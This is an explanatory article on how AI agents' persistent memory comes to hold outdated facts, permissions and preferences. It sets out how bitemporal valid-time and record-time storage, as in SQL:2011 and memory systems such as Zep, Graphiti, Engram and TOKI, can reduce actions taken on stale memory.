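# Valid time and record time as safeguards against outdated agent memory

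## How an agent's memory comes to hold outdated facts

Agent memory is the information that an AI agent keeps from one session to the next. An agent here is a program built around a large language model. The program sends the model a prompt, a text containing instructions, the user's request and any other material the task needs. The model's reply may contain a command, such as to run code, book a flight or issue a refund. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends.

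The model keeps nothing from these exchanges, because using a model does not change it. According to Anthropic's guide for developers building agents on Claude, *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever the agent built up disappears when the session ends. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Without memory, it has to work out the directory layout again every Monday, and it retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

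Developers give agents a memory store that outlasts the session. On MemoryArena, a set of tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones, Du reports that completion fell from over 80% to about 45% when researchers replaced an agent that had active memory with one that had only a long prompt. But Du also warns that recalling outdated information can be worse than recalling nothing. For example, an agent with stored memory may act on a permission that somebody withdrew last month, which an agent that forgets everything cannot do. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classify agents by whether what they store can affect later tasks. An "episodic" agent resets between tasks, however long each task runs, whereas an "always-on" agent may wake only once a day, but what it stored earlier can shape, or even authorise, what it does next.

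### From conversation to prompt

Du describes memory as two operations attached to the agent's ordinary loop:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The first line covers reading. At step t, the model π chooses an action a based on the new input x, what the read operation R finds in the memory M, and the current goals g. The second line covers writing. The operation U produces the next state of the memory from the old state, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. Besides appending, U can summarise, remove duplicates, settle contradictions and delete. Much of what follows depends on how well it does these things.

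GitHub (2026) describes how its Copilot coding agents write memories. When an agent finds something that later tasks may need, it calls a tool to store a short record. In GitHub's example, the agent records that the API version must match between the client library, the server routes and the documentation, lists the three places in the code that support this, and gives a reason for remembering it. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, worked in a similar way and relied on strong cues, such as a user's request to remember a July trip to Singapore. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process a year later that picks out what to keep from past chats.

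Many systems then turn each stored statement into an embedding. A second, smaller model converts the sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, which one can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction, and its training makes sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same small model converts the question too. The store compares the question's arrow q with the arrow m of every stored statement, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

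cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. In this method, called retrieval by similarity, the store returns the five or ten statements with the highest values, and the program pastes them into the prompt. Du writes that such a store can find what is most similar to a question but loses the relations between records.

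Some products skip the embedding step, but their memories can become outdated just as easily. Anthropic's memory stores are folders of text documents that the agent opens with ordinary file tools, and GitHub's agents start each session with the most recent memories about the codebase.

### One service, two ports

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that looks after a company's computers. The assistant stores the sentence "the service runs on port 8000". (A port is the numbered address at which a program on a machine accepts connections.) Some weeks later, engineers migrate the service, and the assistant stores "the service runs on port 8080". Its memory now holds both sentences, because adding the second did not remove the first.

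Suppose someone then asks which port the service uses. The question mentions neither port number, so it matches both stored sentences equally well. The sentences differ only in that number, and their embeddings are nearly identical. The search returns both, and the model receives two unqualified statements that contradict each other.

The store may well have a date for each record, but the model usually doesn't see it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the standard pattern, in which the application puts the text of each fact in the prompt but leaves the timestamp and any mark of invalidity in the record's metadata. The model can then either guess or decline to answer. When Yadav made a small model answer from results without these details, it gave the old value for 35% of changed configuration settings and 15% of changed software versions, in sets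 of 20 to 30 cases each. Versions are easier because the higher number is usually the newer one, whereas a higher port number isn't necessarily newer.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures the retrieval half of the problem on real facts. It uses 892 facts from the open database Wikidata that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as a player's team or a country's head of government. The test stores each fact's versions in chronological order, then asks for the current value without naming any value. On the 468 facts held back for the final test, plain cosine search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current version first for 46.4%. It ranked a different fact first for only 0.6%, so it nearly always found the right fact but chose between versions about as well as a coin toss. For 97.4% of the questions, the top five results contained both a current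 and an outdated version, which Murshed calls contamination. Every fact in the test had changed, so the figures don't measure how common changed facts are in a working agent's memory.

The same error can also occur when the store holds only the old version. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that they are in Singapore and want somewhere to eat dinner. The user later flies home and has no reason to mention it. When they next ask for take-out that is still open, the answer begins with the time in Singapore and a list of restaurants there. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a user who cycles to work every day mentions, months later, breaking a leg playing basketball. The user never brings up cycling again, and a search for memories about commuting still finds the bicycle. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on memory in multi-agent systems, calls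 this implicit invalidation, meaning that something the memory depended on has changed but nobody has declared the memory false. Explicit invalidation, such as a revocation or a replacement value, at least gives the store information it can use to correct the memory.

### Permissions, preferences and facts

How much an outdated memory matters depends on what the agent uses it for. The old port number is an outdated fact about the world, and Ding and colleagues treat such facts as evidence for the agent to weigh with its other evidence. If the agent tries port 8000, the connection will probably fail, which is a sign that something has changed.

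*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) uses "Book my usual airline" as an example for preferences. Suppose the user switched airlines in the spring. The agent treats the stored preference as a standing instruction, so it books the old carrier without asking. The booking succeeds, and the user may find out from the confirmation email. The result is a change fee and some annoyance, but an outdated dietary restriction could do more harm.

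Shen and colleagues give an example of an outdated permission. A company's old policy let one operator transfer up to $1,000,000, but the company has since revoked it. If an agent retrieves the old policy and executes the transfer, it acts without authorisation, and the money may not be recoverable. Contrary evidence may expose a wrong fact before the agent acts on it, but a wrong permission is harder to catch because the agent often consults that same permission to find out whether it may act.

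These categories can overlap. Ding and colleagues describe a preference for fast checkout that becomes, over many conversations, permission to skip confirmation on purchases. Hu and Ramachandran found that small models sometimes followed an old note even when the prompt also contained a current and authoritative value that contradicted it.

### What counts as a stale memory

A stale memory is a stored statement that was once true and no longer is. GitHub's engineers say their main worry is "outdated, incorrect, or even maliciously injected memories". It helps to distinguish these three problems because they need different remedies.

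Some memories were never true. The model that extracted them may have misread the conversation or mistaken a joke for a plan. Such a memory was not true during any period, so no end date would be accurate, and the memory has to be corrected instead.

Shen and colleagues point out that checking where a record came from can catch false content planted by an attacker, since the record has an outside author. The same check does not catch the revoked transfer policy, because the company's own staff wrote it and it was genuine at the time.

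A model's training knowledge also goes out of date. A model that finished training before an election may name the previous head of government, even without a memory store. Murshed separates this problem from outdated memory by asking what happens after the agent has stored both the old and the new value. The usual fix for outdated training knowledge is to give the model current information, but in the port case the prompt already contains both values.

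An agent can be right to keep an outdated statement. *PACMI* (2026), a study of how to invalidate memories in long-running agents, grades an answer as an error if it relies on an old memory as if it were current, but not if it cites the memory as history. For example, port 8000 is the right answer to a question about where the service ran before the migration, and an engineer tracing an old fault may need to know that. Deleting every superseded statement would prevent some wrong answers but would also lose these right ones.

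### The proposal and what it depends on

Database designers can keep old values without confusing them with new ones by storing two times with every fact. Valid time is the period during which the fact held in the world. Record time is the period during which the system treated the statement as true. An agent's memory could do the same. It would store an end date for port 8000, a start date for port 8080, and the date on which the assistant learned of each. A search for the current port could then leave out any value whose valid time had ended. The proposal under test is that storing both times reduces the number of actions agents take based on outdated permissions, preferences and facts.

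For the two times to prevent a connection to the wrong port, the following has to go right:

1. Somebody or something reports the change. If the engineers move the service and no message, log or document about it reaches the agent, the store holds port 8000 with no end date.
2. The system matches the report to the right fact. It has to recognise that the new sentence replaces the port of this service, and leave the ports of other services alone. Similarity is a poor guide here, since Yadav found that it separates contradictions from restatements barely better than chance.
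3. The system dates the change correctly. The migration may have happened on Friday and come up in conversation on Monday. An old manual that the agent loads a week later still gives port 8000, and a system that treats the latest arrival as the latest truth would bring the old value back.
4. The system enforces the dates when it reads memory. An end date in the metadata has no effect if the search ignores it.
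5. The model follows what it receives. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, treat finding the information and selecting the valid version as two distinct problems, because a model can answer with the old fact while the newest one sits in the same prompt.
6. The fact still holds when the agent acts. A manager can withdraw a permission in the minutes between the agent's lookup and the transfer, and a memory that was correct at the lookup will then be wrong at the moment the money moves.

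## Valid time and record time in databases

An employer may decide that a raise took effect on 1 August 1983, although a clerk enters it only on 1 December. The August date determines what the company owes the employee, and the December date explains why the payslips in between show the old salary. *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) used this example, which was already a stock one, and defined the two kinds of date much as database designers still do.

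*A Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Clifford and colleagues, 1994) gives the standard definitions, which 44 researchers had reviewed at a workshop the year before. Valid time is when a fact is "true in the modeled reality", and record time, called transaction time in the glossary, is when the fact is current in the database. *Temporal Databases* (2019), a PGCon conference talk, lists five rival pairs of names, one of which includes "record time", the software author Martin Fowler's name for transaction time.

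People usually supply the valid time and can revise it. The database generates the record time from its own clock, and nobody can change it afterwards. Valid time can be in the future, as when a university records in February that a lecturer will leave on 1 March. Record time cannot be later than the current time, because that would mean predicting what the database will contain.

Both times are periods, which databases usually write as half-open intervals. A day d belongs to [a, b) if a ≤ d < b, so [1 March, 8 March) contains 1 March through 7 March but not 8 March. The next period can then begin on 8 March without a gap or an overlap. If both end points counted, the old period would have to end at the last moment before the new one, and that moment depends on whether the clock counts days, seconds or microseconds.

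### A refund limit with one change and one correction

Suppose a shop's support agent keeps its own refund limit in memory. Three reports about the limit reach the memory in March:

- Recorded on 1 March: the agent may refund up to $500 from 1 March.
- Recorded on 10 March: the limit is $100 from 8 March.
- Recorded on 15 March: a correction. The limit from 8 March is $200.

A memory that overwrites old values would now contain $200 and nothing else. A bitemporal table, which stores both times for every fact, contains four rows:

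| Limit | Valid time | Record time |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | [1 March, open) | [1 March, 10 March) |
| $500 | [1 March, 8 March) | [10 March, open) |
| $100 | [8 March, open) | [10 March, 15 March) |
| $200 | [8 March, open) | [15 March, open) |

On 1 March the database inserts a row for the $500 limit, leaving the ends of its valid time and record time open. The report of 10 March shows that this limit ended on 8 March, so part of the row is wrong. The database ends the row's record time at 10 March and inserts two new rows, one for the $500 limit from 1 to 8 March and one for the new limit of $100. On 15 March it ends the record time of the $100 row and inserts a $200 row for the same valid period. The database never changes an existing row except to end its record time.

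One can picture each row as a rectangle, with valid time along one axis and record time along the other. The four rectangles don't overlap, so any pair of dates falls inside at most one of them. The limit for day v, as known on day r, is the amount in the row where

valid_from ≤ v < valid_to and recorded_from ≤ r < recorded_to.

In SQL, the language in which programs query most databases, a question about the limit for 9 March as known on 12 March looks like this:

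```sql
SELECT amount
FROM refund_limit
WHERE agent = 'support'
  AND valid_from <= DATE '2026-03-09'
  AND valid_to > DATE '2026-03-09'
  AND recorded_from <= DATE '2026-03-12'
  AND recorded_to > DATE '2026-03-12';
```

This is an as-of query, and it returns $100. Changing 12 March in the last two lines to 9 March returns $500, and changing it to 16 March returns $200. All three queries look up the limit on 9 March and differ only in how much the store had recorded by the date in the last two lines.

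Now suppose the agent refunded $300 to a customer on 9 March. The refund was within the $500 limit that the agent knew, but over the $200 limit in force. Dates in the memory could not have prevented this, because news of the change only arrived on the 10th. The agent would have had to ask whoever sets the limit before paying. Afterwards, a reviewer can tell from the four rows that the agent read its memory correctly and that a two-day reporting delay caused the error.

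The agent could make the opposite mistake on 12 March. A customer asks for $150, and the agent finds a limit of $100 and refuses. The limit in force was $200, so the customer should have received the money, though the agent again acted correctly on the information in its memory.

"As known" refers to what the store had recorded. An auditor can't tell from the rows whether the agent's search returned the right one on 9 March, or whether the model used it. That requires a log of the prompts.

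### What each time contributes

Before 1985, papers distinguished "physical" from "logical" time, and each defined the pair a little differently. One common test was whether a date depended on the application. Snodgrass and Ahn used the payroll example to show that this test could give either answer, since the day on which a clerk enters a batch of raises also depends on office routine. They asked instead whether a date describes reality or the database's representation of it. Databases fall into four kinds, depending on which of these two times they support. The table shows what each kind would hold about the refund limit on 16 March, with the later names from Jensen and colleagues in brackets.

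| Kind of database | Contents on 16 March | Limit in force on 9 March | Limit on record on 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static (snapshot) | $200 | no answer | no answer |
| Static rollback (transaction-time) | $500; from 10 March $100; from 15 March $200 | no answer | $500 |
| Historical (valid-time) | $500; from 8 March $200 | $200 | no answer |
| Temporal (bitemporal) | the four rows above | $200 | $500 |

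The rollback database is the easiest to misread because it appears to answer both questions. A developer who looks up 9 March finds $500, which was the limit on record but could easily be mistaken for the limit in force. Many memory stores that attach only a creation date to each entry have the same weakness, because the date an entry was stored gets treated as the date of the change.

A database uses valid time to select the value in force. An agent that checks on 16 March how much it may refund gets the right answer from a database that records only valid time, provided that someone has already corrected the entry. This suggests that if recording both times reduces wrong actions, most of the reduction comes from valid time.

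Record time also puts corrections in order. The $100 and $200 rows have the same valid period, and only their record times show which one replaced the other. This ordering assumes that later reports are better informed, which fails when an old document arrives late. Record time also indicates the age of the evidence. If the $200 row is still open in December, its record time shows that it rests on a report from 15 March and that nobody has entered a different limit since. An agent about to pay out a large sum might reasonably want to check that the limit is still current. Finally, the audit of the $300 refund is possible only with record time. Without it, the table would contain only the corrected history, and the agent would appear to have ignored a limit it had never seen.

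### A change in the world or a correction of the record

The reports of 10 March and 15 March each give a new number for the refund limit, so a program that compares each with the stored value would find a contradiction both times. But the 10 March report describes a change in the limit, which was $500 until 8 March, while the 15 March report corrects the record, since the limit was never $100.

After the change, $500 remains in a row with an open record time and a closed valid time, so the store still records it as true for the first week of March. After the correction, $100 remains only in rows with a closed record time, as a value that the store previously recorded as true.

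Confusing a correction with a change, or a change with a correction, can make a proper refund look like a violation. If the memory treats the correction as a change, it ends the $100 limit on 15 March and starts the $200 limit the same day. An auditor would then wrongly conclude that a $150 refund made on 12 March had breached the limit. If the memory instead treats the change of 10 March as a correction, the $100 limit replaces the $500 limit back to 1 March, and a proper $400 refund made on 3 March is wrongly classed as a violation.

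Snodgrass and Ahn's example, a university staff table, contains both a late entry and a corrected error. Merrie's promotion to full professor took effect on 1 December 1982, but the database recorded it on 15 December. A query about Merrie's rank in early December returns "associate" from the database as it stood on 10 December and "full" from the database as it stood on 20 December. Tom's entry, by contrast, wrongly listed Tom as joining as a full professor, and somebody corrected this to associate professor two days after Tom arrived.

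A late report of a change is also a correction. On 9 March the store listed that day's limit as $500. The report of 10 March showed this to be false, so it corrected two days of the record as well as announcing a change as of the 8th. The database needs no special rule for this as long as whoever writes the report supplies the right start date. It can't work out whether "the limit is $200" means "from today" or "it was always $200". Its clock supplies the record time automatically, but people, or the programs that read their messages, have to supply the valid time.

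Sometimes a third date matters, the date a decision was made, which some designers store as decision time. Merrie's promotion took effect on 1 December, but the letter was signed on 11 December, the decision time, and entered in the database on 15 December. Decision time would help if, for instance, the manager who lowered the refund limit had left the company after signing the decision but before it was recorded, and someone later asked whether the manager still had the authority to make it.

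### Why an open end means "until changed"

Each of the four refund rows has at least one open-ended time period, and the database has to store a value for the missing end. In *On the Semantics of "Now" in Databases*, Clifford, Dyreson and colleagues (1997) found problems with both obvious choices.

One is a variable called "now", which moves forward with the clock. On 4 March, the original $500 row would read as valid from 1 March to 4 March. A query that day for the limit on 5 March would return no row, although everyone at the shop expects the limit to stay the same. Clifford and colleagues call this too pessimistic. The answer can also change without any update to the database, since the same query on 6 March would return the $500 row.

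The other candidate is "forever", the latest date the system can represent, which is about 8,000 years away in SQL and in IBM's Db2 database. The row would then mean that the agent may refund $500 in the year 9999, although nobody believes this. Once the actual end date is known, it contradicts the stored date, whereas new information should ideally make the old more precise.

"Forever" is even worse in record time, because it implies that a transaction thousands of years from now will replace the row. Clifford and colleagues propose calling an open end in record time "until changed". This means that the row is current because nobody has replaced it yet, which can be confirmed from the database's own records.

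Earlier authors had used "until changed" for valid time too, and it's a good way to read the $200 row as long as one remembers that a change to the limit reaches the memory only if somebody reports it. Reading an open end as "still true today" relies on what Clifford and colleagues call the punctuality assumption, that the database records every change no later than the moment it takes effect. The refund limit breaks this assumption, since the limit was lowered on 8 March and the memory didn't record the change until the 10th.

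Clifford and colleagues also define a new kind of timestamp to account for the delay. It moves with the clock but marks the most recent days as uncertain. Suppose the shop's managers guarantee that every change will reach the memory within two days. On 9 March, the recorded limit is then certain only up to 7 March. For 8 and 9 March, $500 is likely but not certain, and in fact it was wrong. Updating rows whose end moves with the clock raised further difficulties. *Modification Semantics in Now-Relative Databases* (Torp, Jensen and Snodgrass, 2004) described these as still unexplored and proposed rules for such updates.

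When the end date is unknown, working systems commonly store a far-off date such as 31 December 9999 so that the comparisons in the as-of query work without special treatment. This can mislead an agent if a program copies the date into the prompt. "Limit $200, valid until 31 December 9999" reads like a guarantee, but the record supports only "limit $200 since 8 March, last reported on 15 March, no end known".

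### From the taxonomy to SQL:2011

The definitions took 26 years to reach the SQL standard. According to a history kept at the University of Arizona, where Snodgrass worked, in January 1995 the committee for the next version of SQL accepted a separate part about time. Disagreements within the international standards body ended that project in 2001. Many of its ideas returned in SQL:2011, which appeared in December 2011.

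The standard has its own vocabulary. A table with an application-time period stores valid time, in two ordinary date columns that the designer declares to be the start and end of one half-open period. A system-versioned table stores record time: whenever a program updates or deletes a row, the database keeps the old version and stamps it with the period during which it was current. A designer can combine the two, and the result is a bitemporal table. In the standard's syntax, the query about 9 March as known on 12 March becomes shorter:

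```sql
SELECT amount
FROM refund_limit
  FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-03-12 00:00:00'
WHERE agent = 'support'
  AND valid_period CONTAINS DATE '2026-03-09';
```

System time comes from the database's clock, so it can't show when an earlier system recorded something. If a developer loads the shop's three old reports into a new system-versioned table on 16 March, all three get a record time starting on 16 March, and a query for the table's contents as of the 9th or the 12th returns nothing. An agent's memory has to keep record time from the day it starts, or store the old arrival dates in ordinary columns.

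Database support for temporal tables is patchy. According to jOOQ's *Temporal tables*, part of the documentation for a tool that generates SQL for many databases, "a few dialects" support them, and some of these implement only one of the two kinds or use their own syntax.

| Database | Valid time | Record time |
|---|---|---|
| Db2 | since version 10 | since version 10 |
| Teradata | since version 13.10 | since version 13.10 |
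| Oracle | in its SQL:2011 form since version 12c | since version 9i |
| MariaDB | since version 10.4 | since version 10.3 |
| SQL Server | not built in | since the 2016 version |
| PostgreSQL | constraints only, since version 18 | through triggers and add-ons |

A "yes" in such a table may not mean full support. The Arizona history quotes a blog post on Oracle 12c that found the concepts sound but the implementation incomplete, with no temporal joins or integrity constraints. The post also shows how to store decision time in Oracle. The SQL standard has no place for decision time. A table can have at most one application-time period and one system-time period, according to O'Reilly's *The SQL Standard*, a chapter of the textbook *Time and Relational Theory*.

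### What the second time costs

Storage is the smallest drawback. Snodgrass and Ahn considered keeping a complete copy of the table for every past state but rejected it as impractical, because each copy would repeat every unchanged row. Putting start and end dates on each row avoids most of this duplication. A new report adds at most three rows, and only when it concerns the middle of an existing period. For example, a limit of $50 for 20 and 21 March only would add one row for those days and two for the $200 limit before and after them. In *Temporal Databases*, Snodgrass and Ahn were already crediting the falling price of storage with spurring the field in August 1985. An agent's memories also take up little space, since they are mostly short sentences. Deletion is more awkward because it only closes a row's record time. If a user asks the agent to forget something permanently, the developer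 needs a separate procedure to remove it.

Queries become harder to write, and mistakes in them are hard to notice. If the developer leaves the two lines on record time out of the as-of query, it returns every amount that the store has ever held for 9 March: $500, $100 and $200. If the developer keeps the condition that record time is still open but forgets the one on valid time, the query returns $500 and $200. In both cases the model would receive contradictory limits, even though every date in the table is correct. Murshed measured the same contamination in stores without valid times.

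The audit is even harder, because a developer has to match each refund with the limits table twice, once as known on the day of the refund and once as known today, to find all refunds that were within the known limit but over the actual one. SQL also lacks an operator that temporal database theorists call PACK, which merges neighbouring periods with the same value. Suppose someone confirms the $200 limit on 20 April and the program stores this as a new valid period. A simple query for when the $200 limit began then returns 20 April, the latest start date, and the developer has to write the merging step by hand to get 8 March.

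Updates can go wrong too, as the developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, found this year. Version 18 added what the PostgreSQL Global Development Group calls temporal constraints, which can, for example, stop two rows from giving different limits for the same agent and day. Version 19 was meant to add the standard's FOR PORTION OF clause, which changes a value for part of a period and splits the row automatically. The developers withdrew the clause on 15 September 2026, weeks before the release.

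*Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026), a developer's blog post, reproduces the fault with a racing driver's contract, stored as one row covering 2007 to 2013. One program changes the team for 2007 to 2010. Before it finishes, a second program tries to change the team for 2011, has to wait, and then rechecks the row. The row now covers only 2007 to 2010, so it no longer matches. A new row covers 2010 to 2013, but it didn't exist when the second program's command began, so under PostgreSQL's default settings the command can't read it. The database reports zero rows updated and raises no error, and the change for 2011 is lost.

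On pgsql-hackers, the developers' mailing list, the feature's author had already reported "a lot of lost updates/deletes" under these settings, and the draft documentation described how to avoid them by first locking the affected rows with a separate query. Peter Eisentraut, who withdrew the clause, did not find it "a convincing feature with that limitation". *PostgreSQL 19 Released!* (2026) announced version 19 on 19 November, and developers using it still have to write the update and the inserts by hand to split a valid period. Any agent memory where several processes write at once needs the same care. A process that doesn't check how many rows it has changed will continue as though it had stored the new refund limit.

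## How agent memory systems store the two times

An agent needs record time to work out whether a user knew about a trip before paying for it, and valid time to work out whether the trip was still planned on 27 January. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Time and Space*, use these two questions to show how a single timestamp conflates the two times. In their comparison of published designs, older systems such as MemGPT and Generative Agents keep one timestamp per memory, while some newer ones keep both times.

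Zep, a commercial memory service that developers connect to their agents, is the best known of the newer systems. According to Zep's *Context Graph overview*, the service uses Graphiti, the company's open-source engine. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025), a paper written entirely by company employees, describes how the engine turns a conversation into dated facts.

### From a chat message to a dated fact

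Suppose an engineer writes to the assistant on Monday, 9 March 2026: "We moved the billing service to port 8080 last Friday." Graphiti processes the message in four steps:

1. It stores the message unchanged, as an "episode", together with the time at which the engineer sent it.
2. A language model lists the people and things that the message mentions, here the engineer, the billing service and port 8080. It also sees the four messages before it, but only as context. Graphiti searches for existing entries with similar names, and the model decides whether "the billing service" is one of them.
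3. The model extracts facts, each of which links two entries. One fact is that the billing service runs on port 8080.
4. The model receives the fact and the time of the message and works out the dates. Counting back from Monday, "last Friday" becomes 6 March.

The prompt for the last step contains rules for incomplete dates. A year alone is treated as 1 January of that year, and a fact with no indication of time gets no date. A fact in the present tense starts at the time of the message. If the engineer had written only that the service runs on port 8080, Graphiti would have dated the move to Monday, three days after it happened.

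Graphiti gives each fact four timestamps. Two of them, "valid" and "invalid", mark the start and end of valid time. The other two, "created" and "expired", record when Graphiti stored the fact and when it marked the fact as ended. The fact about port 8080 has a "valid" timestamp of 6 March and a "created" timestamp of 9 March, and its "invalid" and "expired" timestamps are empty.

### How a contradiction ends the old fact

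The memory still contains port 8000. Graphiti looks up existing facts with a similar meaning and uses a language model to judge whether the new fact contradicts any of them. If it does, and the valid periods overlap, Graphiti sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. The fact about port 8000 therefore gets an end date of 6 March. When two facts conflict, the one that arrived later takes priority. This rule is sensible as long as reports arrive in order.

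The dates Graphiti stores for the refund limit from the previous section depend on how the manager words the correction of 15 March. If it reads "the limit has been $200 since 8 March", the $200 fact starts on 8 March and the $100 fact ends on the day it began. The $100 fact's valid period is then empty, which is right because that limit was never in force. If the correction reads "the limit is $200", the present-tense rule dates the new fact to 15 March. Graphiti then records the correction as a change, with the $100 limit in force for a week.

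Four timestamps on one fact also hold less information than the four rows of the refund table. As Rasmussen and colleagues describe it, Graphiti writes the end date into the existing fact instead of adding a row. After the 10 March report, the $500 fact is valid from 1 to 8 March. A standard as-of query for the limit on 9 March, as known on 9 March, would skip this fact, although the store still listed $500 as the limit that day. A developer can get the right answer by ignoring any end date that Graphiti added after 9 March. But each fact holds only one end date, so correcting that date later would erase the earlier version.

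When an agent searches its memory, Zep puts each fact into the prompt with its date range, so the model can see that the fact about port 8000 has ended. But the search can still return ended facts. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise Zep in *Beyond Dialogue Time* for ignoring time during retrieval.

### Engram writes first and compares later

Graphiti needs several language-model calls for a single message. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (Liuyin Wang, 2026) presents Engram, which moves this work out of the conversation. When a message arrives, Engram appends it to the store with the event date and the arrival date, and computes an embedding. This step has a budget of 50 milliseconds and uses no language model. A background process later extracts the facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "billing service, port, 8080". Each fact has the same four timestamps as in Graphiti,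 plus a pointer to the fact it replaced.

Engram's background process starts with comparisons that take little compute. If an existing fact has the same subject and predicate as a new one but a different object, the new fact is probably an update. Embeddings help find the same attribute under another name. The process also checks whether one statement merely contains the other, since "port 8080 on the new server" adds detail to "port 8080" without contradicting it. When both the contradiction and the order of the dates are clear, Engram sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. It sends only ambiguous cases to a language model.

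The delay can lead an agent to act on outdated memory. Until the background process has run, the new port exists only in a raw message, and the fact about port 8000 is still recorded as valid. A withdrawn permission would also still be recorded as valid until then.

Engram can filter its results by date before it builds the prompt. But it also adds excerpts from the original conversations to the extracted facts, because Wang found during development that facts alone lost too much detail. An old excerpt may mention port 8000 without an end date, so the outdated value can still reach the prompt after Engram has closed the fact.

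### One memory with many versions

In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026), each memory has a permanent identity node that contains only an identifier. The content is in separate version nodes attached to the identity node, each with its own valid time and record time. The refund limit would be one memory with three versions. Links to related memories also attach to the identity node, so updates don't break them.

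The store keeps one search index for the current versions of memories and another for all versions. A search of the current index can return only the latest version of each memory, so if a limit changes from $500 to $100, the old limit would stay out of the prompt. This works only if the agent's model records the change with the tool that updates an existing memory. If it uses the tool that saves a new memory instead, the store has two current limits.

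Queries about the past are less reliable. Niksarli and Baheti write that an update ends the old version's record time but leaves its valid time open, whereas a deletion ends both. After the change of 10 March, the $500 version would still be valid from 1 March with no end. Their tool for searching the past filters by valid time, so a search for the limit on 9 March would match both $500 and $100. Also requiring that a version's record time has not ended would remove $500, but then a search for 3 March would return nothing. The bitemporal table avoids both errors with its second row for the $500 limit.

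### TOKI and its guarantees

Graphiti and Engram each have a built-in way of choosing between two contradictory facts. In TOKI, by Ziming Wang (2026), the developer chooses among four methods, called operators. In Wang's example, a patient's record lists penicillin from March, and on 15 April somebody reports amoxicillin:

- Last-writer-wins keeps amoxicillin because it arrived later.
- Evidence-weighted merge keeps the drug with the higher stored confidence.
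- Await-confirmation waits for a clinician to decide.
- Per-rule policy looks up the answer in a table, such as the hospital's list of approved drugs.

TOKI defines two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and predicate, different objects, and overlapping valid periods. The operator chosen to resolve the contradiction ends the losing fact's record time and stores the winning fact as a current row. It also writes an audit row recording where both facts came from and which operator was used. Ordinary searches skip these audit rows. Like the graph-native store, the published algorithm does not end the losing fact's valid time, so a query for what was true in March, according to today's records, would miss the penicillin.

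Wang proves that TOKI excludes three kinds of failure, each under certain conditions:

| Failure | Safeguard | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A language model judges the same contradiction twice and picks different winners | A log of verdicts | TOKI logs each verdict before it commits the change and reuses it afterwards; the facts, prompt, model, seed, temperature and tool output are the same |
| Simultaneous changes in confidence leave the agent's cached belief out of step with the evidence | Serializable isolation, under which simultaneous transactions have the same result as if they had run one after another | The calling code names the subject and predicate that need this protection |
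| The losing fact disappears | The audit row | The change goes through one of the four operators |

A weaker isolation level brings back the kind of error that led PostgreSQL's developers to withdraw their clause. Last-writer-wins, for example, requires only a level at which one update can silently overwrite another.

These guarantees don't cover whether the winning claim is true. If the judge wrongly keeps a $500 refund limit, the log makes it keep $500 every time. But the log did make verdicts repeatable in Wang's experiment with a deliberately variable judge. TOKI gave no inconsistent verdicts in 245 pairs of trials, while versions without the log gave them in 17% to 20% of pairs on average.

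Wang also examined six existing memory systems and found at least one of the three failures in each. Zep and Graphiti keep ended facts, but Wang still counts them as losing the old fact because the criterion requires a versioned audit row. This standard is stricter than most developers would apply, and Wang's own system was built to meet it.

### What LongMemEval tests

Developers of these systems most often cite a test called *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which has 500 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. In the version that most developers use, each question comes with a history of about 50 chat sessions, or 115,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Language models simulated the conversations that contain the answers, and human experts rewrote the questions and edited about 70% of those conversations. The user usually reveals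 facts in passing, such as by mentioning a new car when asking for help with car insurance.

Su and colleagues count 78 knowledge-update questions and 133 temporal-reasoning questions among the 500. A knowledge-update question asks about a detail of the user's life that has changed, and the system should give the latest value. A language model grades the answers and is instructed to accept one that also mentions the old value, as long as the updated value is correct. Accepting both values is fair in a conversation, but an agent that has to connect to a port can use only one port number.

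Temporal questions require the system to combine session dates with dates the user mentions, for instance to calculate how many days passed between two events. The grader accepts 19 days when the answer is 18. These questions test whether a system can place events in time, which is a different skill from noticing that a fact has expired. The other questions cover details from a single session, the user's preferences, and information spread over several sessions.

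### Scores and missing comparisons

The usual baseline is to put the entire history in the prompt. Zep and Engram both beat it overall:

| System and answering model | Overall, full history | Overall, with memory | Knowledge-update questions | Temporal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep, GPT-4o mini | 55.4% | 63.8% | 74.4% (full history: 76.9%) | 54.1% (full history: 36.5%) |
| Zep, GPT-4o | 60.2% | 71.2% | 83.3% (full history: 78.2%) | 62.4% (full history: 45.1%) |
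| Engram, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.2% | 83.6% | 87.5% (no baseline) | 81.1% (no baseline) |

Both sets of results come from people with an interest in the product. Rasmussen and colleagues work for the company that sells Zep, and Liuyin Wang, an independent researcher, offers Engram under both free and commercial licences. Zep's figures date from the winter of 2024–25 and come from tests with models that are now old.

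Knowledge-update questions are the closest test of stale memory, and Zep's results on them are mixed. Out of 78 questions, it gained four correct answers with GPT-4o but lost two with GPT-4o mini. Its largest improvement with GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 56.7%, was on preference questions, which don't specifically test changes over time.

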